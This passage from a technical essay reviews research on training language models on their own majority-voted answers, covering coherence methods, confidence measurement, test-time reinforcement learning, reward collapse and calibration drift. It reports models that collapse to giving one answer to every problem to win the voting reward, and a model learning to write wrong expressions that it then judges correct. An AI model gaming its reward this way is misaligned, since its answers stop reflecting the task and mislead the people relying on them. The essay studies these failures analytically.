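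List and Pettit describe other solutions. A group can vote only on P and Q and work out "P and Q" from the results, which here gives a yes to all three. Or it can accept a statement only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, where k is the number of statements, which guarantees it never accepts both a statement and its negation. For three statements the threshold is two-thirds. No answer in the example exceeds it, so the developer would leave all three questions out of the training data. For 100 linked statements the threshold is 99%, and few answers to hard questions would exceed it.

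### Training for coherence

Developers can also choose training answers that are consistent with one another. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start with a "seed" statement, which the model can write itself. The model then writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each one is true. The method considers the consistent ways to label every statement true or false, and chooses the most probable one, multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels to get the probability of each combination. It then fine-tunes the model on the result.

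In the example with P and Q, suppose the model gives P and Q probabilities of 0.7 each and "P and Q" a probability of 0.4. If each question is judged separately, the answers are yes, yes and no. The most probable consistent combination is yes, yes and yes, with a product of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196. Accepting only one of P and Q gives 0.126. Requiring the three answers to be consistent would therefore reverse the answer to the third question.

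The published method would miss this contradiction, though, because it compares each statement only with the seed. Any two of the three answers (yes, yes and no) are compatible, but all three together are not.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. On a set of claims about people, places and things, accuracy rose from 71.7% with ordinary prompting to 83.5% after training on the model's own statements. Without the consistency step, it reached 77.5%. They also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% after.

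Another of their experiments supports the skeptic. They trained the model on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", then asked about the relationship in both directions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 95.3% of questions correctly in the direction of the training statements but only 2.2% in reverse, like the child with the multiplication song. Training on implications as well raised the reverse score to 48.3% but lowered the score in the original direction to 87.9%. On two similar tests that linked people to descriptions, the reverse scores reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

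A model can therefore learn a statement and still be unable to use what follows from it. This is only indirect evidence about training on a model's own answers, because these statements came from outside the model. A model already tends to give the answers that win a vote, so they may fit better with its other answers.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a broader test of coherence to a whole set of labels. They ask the model to label claims true or false, and score the set D with

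U(D) = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

where y_i is the label of claim x_i, I(D) counts logical conflicts between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. A search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

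The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and on labels from GPT-4o, with a vote over ten samples for each claim. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | GPT-4o's voted labels | Llama's coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
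| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blog author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The outside labels were correct answers except in the third row, where they were individual human annotators' judgments. Coherent labels did almost as well as correct ones and better than voted ones. But the voted labels came from a different model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

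The logical check mattered less than the sum. Removing the check made results on the misconceptions test only moderately worse, but on the third task the search then almost always ended with every claim given the same label. The check compares only pairs of claims, so it too would miss the contradiction about P and Q. The sum might catch it, since a capable model given P and Q labeled true should predict that "P and Q" is true.

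Coherence can't give a model a standard it lacks. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing. This fits the view that training brings out what the model already held. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory in which debate, repeated self-labeling and Wen and colleagues' method all maximize the joint likelihood of the model's behaviors, with that likelihood coming from the pretrained model.

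A set of labels can also be consistent without reflecting truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. With almost every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. When they added a remark to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. They did not test fine-tuning, but they did test a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples in its own prompt. A model trained on such labels might use "true" consistently, but to mean something like "left-leaning".

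### Whether answer frequencies measure confidence

So far, the skeptic has accepted that a model may be more or less confident in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what researchers mean by this and whether they can measure a model's confidence. Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences, or degrees of confidence.

Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally. Researchers support these statements with measurements, and many want to train models to report their confidence honestly, which makes sense only if models have levels of confidence to report.

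The metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. The most promising argument is that credences best explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way around a space described in text. Probes, which are small networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, also do better than chance. But a model might contain this information without believing anything, and even if it has beliefs, they need not come in degrees.

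According to the epistemic claim, the usual measurements may fail to track credences even if models have them. The measurements are of three kinds:

- Stated confidence: the researcher asks how sure the model is. The reply is itself a random sample, so another run may give another number.
- Answer frequency: if the model names the same director of a film in 95 of 100 runs, the researcher infers a credence of about 95%. But the frequency depends on the temperature and other sampling settings, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest removing this distortion by using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why frequencies should reflect credences.
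- Output probability: the researcher reads off the probability of a token such as "Yes". But credences are about propositions, and many tokens can express the same one.

It is hard to determine a model's credence from its output probabilities. Suppose a model asked whether a statement is true gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and "Probably" 0.12, with the rest spread over irrelevant words. Its credence is 50% if we count only "Yes" and 60% if we add "Sure". If we then divide by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No", it is 75%. All three calculations leave out "Probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

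These doubts matter especially here because training on selected answers changes the frequency itself. In the running example, the model gave A on half of its runs before training and on about 99% afterwards. If the frequency measures credence, the model has become much more confident. If it doesn't, the change is not evidence about the model's confidence. Without any training, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would also make the model give A on about 99% of runs, if each answer is a single token, and nobody would say that this had changed its beliefs. Training differs because it changes the weights and could therefore change a credence stored in them, but we can't tell from the frequency whether it did. Measuring the frequency only at temperature 1 doesn't solve this, because training changes the distribution at that temperature too.

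In the example with P and Q, the model answered yes to P and to Q two-thirds of the time each before training, and to "P and Q" one-third of the time. These frequencies are coherent as credences, but training on three separate votes moves them toward 1, 1 and 0, which are not. Someone who thinks the training changes the model's beliefs must therefore either treat the frequencies as credences and accept that training made the model less rational, or deny that they are credences and give up the new frequencies as evidence that its credences have changed.

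The best reply is that doubts about a measurement are not evidence that there is nothing to measure. Keeling and Street call credences in models plausible, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticizes arguments that try to debunk the idea that models have minds. Someone who defines belief by dispositions also doesn't need a hidden quantity behind the behavior. Either way, the case for belief needs evidence from behavior that the training did not directly target.

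*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) partly answers the problem of rewording by defining a model's credence over all equivalent wordings of a question and its answers. It treats frequencies and stated confidence as estimates of that credence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal to attribute beliefs only when conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are met. The use condition is hard to satisfy. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), models' reported beliefs did not fully account for their actions for any model on any dataset. Answering A often, or stating it confidently, may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do when something depends on A.

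### Where the three views disagree

The three views imply different behavior on new questions and wordings. If training has made the model believe an answer, the model should give that answer however the question is phrased, and rely on it in its plans. If the model already believed the answer, training should make it firmer mainly where the model leaned that way before. If the model has only a habit, it should give the answer most reliably in the wording used for training, and less reliably as questions differ more from that wording. Models trained on voted answers do improve on new questions, which counts against a habit tied to exact wordings but doesn't show that they believe any particular answer.

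The two views also differ over whether the model's confidence still tracks truth after training. A belief can be overconfident, so poor calibration alone doesn't refute the claim that the model believes its answers. But if training only brought out beliefs the model already held, a measure of confidence other than how often it gives an answer, such as its choice between the arguments for A and for B, should distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The skeptic expects the model to seem equally certain of answers that won the vote narrowly and those that won by a wide margin, and to give up both equally readily when it meets contrary evidence.

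The last dispute is whether it matters which method selected the answer, a vote or a verifier. On a dispositional account, it doesn't matter as long as the resulting dispositions are the same. On the view that the model already held the answer, it matters a lot, because training on a vote strengthens the model's existing preference, while training on a verifier's choice can reverse it. A skeptic thinks that neither method gives the model the grounds for its answer, but that separate votes can teach it contradictory answers, which a sound verifier would rule out. To settle this, researchers would need questions where the vote selects A and the verifier selects B, and would train one copy of the model on each answer. If the copy trained on B returns to A when someone rewords the question, while the other copy keeps A, then training on the verifier's answer has produced a habit and left the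 old preference in place.

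## Whether single answers become as accurate as the vote, and for how long

After one round of imitation, PaLM-540B's single answers were almost as accurate as its original votes. Later experiments use reinforcement learning and take a new vote at every step, and single answers can then become more accurate than the original vote. But if training continues long enough over many problems, accuracy falls again, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every question.

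### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without using the answers, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, they took a vote over 64 responses, then used the voting reward to update the model with GRPO on 32 of those responses. They trained a separate copy of the model for each test. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training. AMC is an easier contest than AIME.

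| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
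| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% | not reported |

The gains in mathematics were large, but AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, where several models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, the gains were small and one model got worse. Copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one test also improved on the others, so they had learned more than the answers to that test.

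### How single answers can pass the vote

He and colleagues compared two of these models with votes over 1,024 samples from the untrained versions. The vote was right 37.3% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 50.8% for the 7-billion one. After training, single answers reached 48.9% and 68.1%. (The paper names the test as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores are identical to the AMC scores in the table, so this is probably a mistake.)

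If training had only made the model certain of each question's original majority answer, its single answers would have become exactly as accurate as the original vote. The smaller model finished 11.6 points above that vote, so it must have come to answer correctly some questions on which the vote was wrong. The majority answer must have changed on some of these questions, but the convergence theorem assumes that it never changes. The untrained model favored a wrong answer on these questions, which also counts against the simplest version of the view that the model already held its answers, though it may have occasionally given the right one.

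Zuo and colleagues explain the result partly by what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward, zero, to every wrong answer that differs from it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Its wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6% of responses. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with three of 16 responses, one response is correct, and the other 12 give other wrong answers. Those 12 get the correct reward. If instead the group contains eight As, five Bs and three Cs, and B is correct, only the three Cs get the correct reward.

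The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because about 87% of this model's single answers on AIME were wrong. Giving every response a reward of zero would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. When the label is wrong, only wrong answers get a positive advantage under GRPO, so lucky hits can't make the correct answer more likely on that question. Any such improvement has to come from a later vote with a different winner or from training on other questions.

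Training a model on some questions seems to affect its answers to others. He and colleagues first trained a model on one MATH-500 problem at a time, rewarding confident responses instead of using a vote. On 22 of 25 problems, this didn't change whether its greedy answer was right. They then trained it separately on six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These two were favorable cases, though, because the model had also corrected each one when trained on it alone.

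### Gains that may not come from the vote

Some of the improvement in these experiments has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% right, compared with 36.3% on the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, the model got 71.2% right with an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on moderately hard ones is probably losing points for rambling or for failing to state an answer clearly. The same faults would make the untrained model's vote less accurate, and so easier to beat.

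A more serious objection comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites it as finding that even random rewards can improve some base models. Qwen models are the best-known case. If a reward that ignores the answers can raise accuracy, a rise under voting doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also lists contamination, meaning that the model saw test questions in earlier training, as a possible source of such gains.

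The claim that single answers become more accurate than the original vote is very vulnerable to this objection, because all the comparisons with that vote use Qwen2.5-Math models. The improvements in other model families are less vulnerable. Zuo and colleagues tested more families partly in response to Shao and colleagues, and the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 61.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 52.4% to 57.8% for Ministral-8B. Training the same models with random rewards would show how much of the improvement came from the votes.

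Random rewards also can't explain why training on votes and training on correct answers have opposite effects on the same model, a difference that appears only in longer runs.

### The peak and the collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same voting reward but tested the model on questions it had not trained on. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, sampled 32 responses to each of 16 problems at every step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from AIME contests before 2024, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection mostly from a contest-training website. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. They averaged single-answer accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

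At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy with all three training sets: MATH, AIME and DAPO. With MATH and AIME, it did about as well as training on correct answers. With DAPO, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first. Training on votes then peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of training on correct answers, and collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen any of them twice. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data.

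During the collapse on DAPO, the voting reward jumped while accuracy fell, and the model's distribution moved sharply away from the original model's. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal strategy under the voting reward. If a model always gives the same answer, every vote is unanimous.

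According to the convergence theorem, each question's original majority answer should take over. That doesn't describe this outcome, because the model did not favor 1 on thousands of unrelated problems before this training. We also wouldn't say that the collapsed model had come to believe all those answers were 1.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an even clearer example of the habit the skeptic has in mind, giving an answer without believing it. After 846 steps of training on votes over science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then answered 0. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could keep its reasoning and learn to answer 0 regardless.

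He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that a model can compute without outside help, and found the same rise and fall with each. The decline was slow with voting and with one measure of certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

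Models vary widely in how long they can train this way before they collapse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses showed no such failure in the same comparison. Larger models tended to collapse sooner than smaller ones from the same family. In a deliberately harsh test, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using the test to choose a base model, since it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with correct answers.

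### Few problems and many

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. With the smallest set, the model practiced every problem 600 times, and with the largest it saw most of them only once. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the experiment with different random subsets, training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always did.

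They argue that a small set lets the model learn isolated answers without changing how it responds in general. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a related reason. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time, so all its responses earn the same reward and training on that question stops. With a large set, new questions keep arriving, and training keeps pushing the model toward an answer that wins every vote.

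The limit is not the same everywhere. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 919 AIME problems for ten passes without a collapse.

He and colleagues also trained the model on a small set of problems where almost every majority answer was wrong. To build the set, they sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and chose 32 problems where a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. During training, each vote used eight new responses. Only one or two of the 32 votes were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

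The model therefore became more committed to wrong answers on these 32 problems while getting better at others. It can't have learned any correct answers from the labels, so it must have picked up something more general, such as a clearer format or a more consistent way of reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on new questions can rise without the model learning anything true about the old ones. But because this was a Qwen model and the labels were nearly all wrong, random rewards might have worked just as well, so it is weak evidence that the vote caused the rise.

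### Why a model might give one answer to everything

Ding offers a mathematical explanation of why adding problems can cause a collapse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability p. Training draws three samples and rewards those that match the majority. Let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of +. On average, an update changes z in proportion to

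F = p(1 − p) · [P(+ wins | first sample is +) − P(− wins | first sample is −)]

If the first sample is +, then + wins unless both of the others are −, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)². If the first sample is −, the probability that − wins is 1 − p². The difference is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, so

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so if other questions have no effect, training moves the model toward the answer it already favors. The drift is strongest at p ≈ 0.79, where it is 0.096, and fades as p approaches 1.

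But the questions share the network's parameters. Ding writes the log-odds for question i as

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i affects only that question, v affects every question in the same direction, and λ is the strength of this shared effect. In a language model, v might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Suppose p is 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. The drifts are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and v doesn't move. If chance raises the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the drifts become 0.057 and −0.039. Their sum is positive, so v moves further toward +. When the model is more confident, v moves back instead. For example, a rise from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.91 and 0.11 changes the drifts from ±0.072 to 0.067 and −0.076, which have a negative sum. A small shift of both probabilities in the same direction grows when they lie between 0.21 and 0.79 and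 shrinks when they lie outside that range.

The outcome depends on a race between the separate questions and the shared direction. With N questions and a learning rate of η,

dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

The first term is the question's own drift, and it shrinks as N grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't depend on N, because v receives a signal from every question. With more questions, the model takes longer to become confident about each one, which gives a shared nudge more time to grow. The critical number of questions is roughly

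N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² · log[F* / F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random nudge, a is the starting log-odds of the favored answer, and F* is the maximum drift, 0.096. Above this number, every question tends to end up with the same answer. If the model starts with more than 79% on its favored answer to every question, the theory predicts no collapse for any number of questions.

In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, the threshold was about 536 questions. With more questions than that, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The threshold is close to the 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ for the simulation and didn't measure it in a language model. Halving λ raises the threshold about fourfold.

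The theory also fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes. It made little difference whether they picked the problems by the untrained model's pass rate or by its vote share, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The model starts out more confident on easy problems, so a shared nudge should have less room to grow.

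### Testing the explanation in a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The model trained briefly on correct answers, then on its own voted answers. Collapse became more common with more training problems and with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model less confident.

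Ding then built a version that processes the digits twice, once in the original order and once with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one result from the other, so anything that pushes every answer in the same direction cancels out. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, it did collapse, and more often as the bias grew stronger. This is the best evidence for the theory because the experiment removes the suspected cause and then restores it.

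The theory was worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Predictions based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried rewarding the network for a balanced mix of answers across questions. The network stopped giving every question the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow a different shared pattern, also unrelated to the task.

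The theory predicts that taking more samples per vote makes training slightly safer, and in Ding's simulations it did. He et al. found the opposite with a language model, where training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. They suggest that larger votes strengthen the majority faster. Ding has not tested a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible explanation of the collapse but still needs a direct test.

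### Better labels

Besides the risk of collapse, a wrong answer that wins the vote on a single question can grow more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a "false-popular" answer and proposes checking the consensus with a tool. In the running example, the imperfect verifier sometimes accepts A, but most of the samples it accepts would still be B, so a vote among them would choose B.

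Other remedies use no outside check. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) labels an answer correct only if agreement on it is strong, and also labels some answers wrong. In the running example, a 60% threshold would keep A from being labeled correct, but labeling C wrong would still teach the model something without choosing between A and B. But a high threshold can't catch a wrong answer that most samples agree on. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field lacks a formal framework for determining when majority-vote labels are reliable.

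*Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses the votes on a reworded version of each question. When three Qwen models were trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply, while the accuracy of these votes stayed stable. On a dispositional account, giving the same answer to a reworded question is one sign of belief, but it is a weaker sign when the model has been trained directly to do this.

Shafayat and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The second was to take all the votes once, before training, and keep those labels fixed, so the model could no longer earn the maximum reward by answering 1 to every question. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

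The success of fixed labels casts some doubt on part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation. They argue that models become more accurate than their original vote because an improving model gives itself better labels. Shafayat and colleagues got similar gains without updating the labels, at least on new questions.

### When the model checks its answers

He et al. argue that the way to overcome these limits is to reward a model for passing a check. They trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether the expression was correct. This judgment was the reward. Both models did much better with it than with a reward for confident text. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to write wrong expressions that it would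 judge correct, but its accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

Although He and colleagues classify this reward as external, the verdict came from the model itself. The reward worked because checking a sum is easier than finding one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a model can judge answers better than it produces them, but is weaker evidence about information from outside. He and colleagues also compared checking with a reward for confidence, not with a vote. The checker's quality mattered too, as the 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

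### Harder questions and further votes

Training a model on its own voted answers helps less as questions get harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They conclude that the model knew too little about the hardest problems to learn much from its own votes, though the easiest level also had the most to gain from shorter responses.

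Training on easier problems can still help with harder ones. After training on the easiest third of DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well on the contest tests as a copy trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also found that small models could progress from easier to harder versions of addition, copying text and solving mazes. These tasks are a favorable case because the same rules apply at every size.

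Whether voting still helps after training depends on how far the training has gone. It still helped PaLM-540B after its one round of imitation. Zuo and colleagues also found that voting improved their trained models' accuracy, and that both single answers and votes became more accurate during training on AMC.

Shafayat and colleagues got a smaller benefit when they trained on the test questions themselves. Single answers caught up with the vote largely because the model came to answer each question the same way nearly every time, so another vote could add almost nothing. The final votes were only slightly more accurate than those taken before this training.

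## What happens to confidence and coherence

After training on votes, the model in the running example answers A on nearly every run, so users can no longer tell from repeated sampling that only half of its original answers were A. Users without an answer key lose a useful warning sign, even if Keeling and Street are right to question whether the vote share measures anything in the model.

Suppose a model gives its majority answer on 60% of runs for each of ten questions, and that answer is right on six of them. Its confidence, measured by vote share, matches its accuracy, so it is well calibrated. If training raises the vote share of those same answers to 100%, six are still right, but confidence now exceeds accuracy by 40 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures such gaps. It groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group,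 and averages the differences, weighted by group size. In this example, ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority answers as labels and with correct answers as labels. The vote share rose much faster with majority answers. Accuracy rose more slowly than the vote share and leveled off at around step 125, after the vote share had reached its maximum.

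Some of this certainty depends on which samples happened to be drawn. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that on some prompts a new set of samples could produce a different pseudo-label. Once training has made the model give the winning answer nearly every time, sampling no longer shows which answers won by chance.

A verifier doesn't prevent overconfidence either, because rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to express doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this reward causes overconfidence because, without a term that favors variety, every optimal model always gives one particular correct response. That claim is too strong, since a model that uses several correct responses earns just as much reward. Certainty does no harm on a training question whose answer is right, but the model may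 be just as certain on new questions, where it can be wrong.

### Self-training with no selection

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how self-training changes a model's confidence when no vote or verifier selects the answers. In their main loop, Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off, gave one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions. They fine-tuned the model on all its answers, right or wrong, going through the data twice. The new model then answered the same questions, and they repeated the process for five rounds. They ran the loop three times with different random seeds.

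They tested each model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. They distinguished two properties of confidence. The first is its overall level, which they call temperature because dividing the model's scores by a single number can correct it. The second is discrimination, or whether the model is more confident when it is right. They measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

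The untrained model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%, so its confidence had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled its scores until confidence matched accuracy. They then applied the same rescaling to the trained models, so any gap between confidence and accuracy in those models had to come from training.

Over five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567, as did AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704. But by the end, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.049. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 (104 of 120 correct) to 0.800 (about 96).

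Most of the damage was easy to repair. After each round, Sumit and colleagues chose a new rescaling that made the model's answers as uncertain, on average, as those of the calibrated original. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and for all but one training method it brought the calibration error within 0.010 of what they could achieve by using them. It also worked for an 8-billion-parameter model.

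### Why the model becomes more certain

Training on all of a model's plain samples should leave it unchanged apart from noise, and a short calculation shows why. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. If it trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average gradient is

Σ_y p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that p · ∇log p equals ∇p, and the last step uses the fact that probabilities add up to one. In the running example, each sampled A pushes A's score up by 0.5, and each sampled B or C pushes it down by 0.5. Half of the samples are A, so the pushes cancel.

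The standard loop departs from this ideal in two ways. First, it trains twice on a single sampled answer to each question. Suppose a model has three possible answers to each of 100 questions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples one answer to each question and learns it perfectly, it becomes certain of its first choice on about 50 questions, its second on about 30 and its third on about 20. Its answers are as accurate on average as before, but it is now certain of all of them. A second pass through the data moves the model closer to this certainty.

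The second is that the loop samples with a common setting called top-p, here 0.95. At each token, the sampler keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and discards the rest. If one option has a probability of 0.96, the sampler always picks it, and training pushes that probability toward 1. The sampler had only one option at 73% of tokens at the start and at 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforces itself as training continues.

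To measure the two causes, Sumit and colleagues tracked entropy on the trivia answers. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token is certain. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the entropy from one round to the next. Switching off top-p raised this to 85.6%, and fitting each answer once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as predicted, although they ran this version with only one seed. Despite the flat entropy, this version became underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice test.

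A vote violates the condition for a zero gradient much more than top-p does. If only the A responses enter the training data, every example pushes A's score up by 0.5 and none offsets it. Training on votes should therefore add to the overconfidence that the loop shows can arise without selection.

In each round, Sumit and colleagues kept either the half of the answers in which the model was most confident or a random half. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.046 with the confident half and fell short of it by 0.003 with the random half. They used one seed and one selection rule, and they present the result only as a warning.

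They also tested several remedies for overconfidence and collapse. In the table, drift is average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, with the original rescaling. The last column covers the 20% of questions on which the model was most confident.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Drift | Accuracy when most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 0.711 | – | 86.7% |
| Standard loop | 56.7% | 0.704 | +0.049 | 80.0% |
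| Fitting each answer once | 56.9% | 0.727 | −0.017 | 84.4% |
| Ignoring tokens the model is already sure of | 56.8% | 0.714 | −0.019 | 83.1% |
| Rewarding entropy | 56.5% | 0.715 | 0.000 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to confident tokens | 56.5% | 0.742 | −0.132 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | 56.3% | 0.742 | −0.069 | 88.3% |
| Replacing half of the answers with correct ones | 56.9% | 0.720 | −0.190 | 88.1% |

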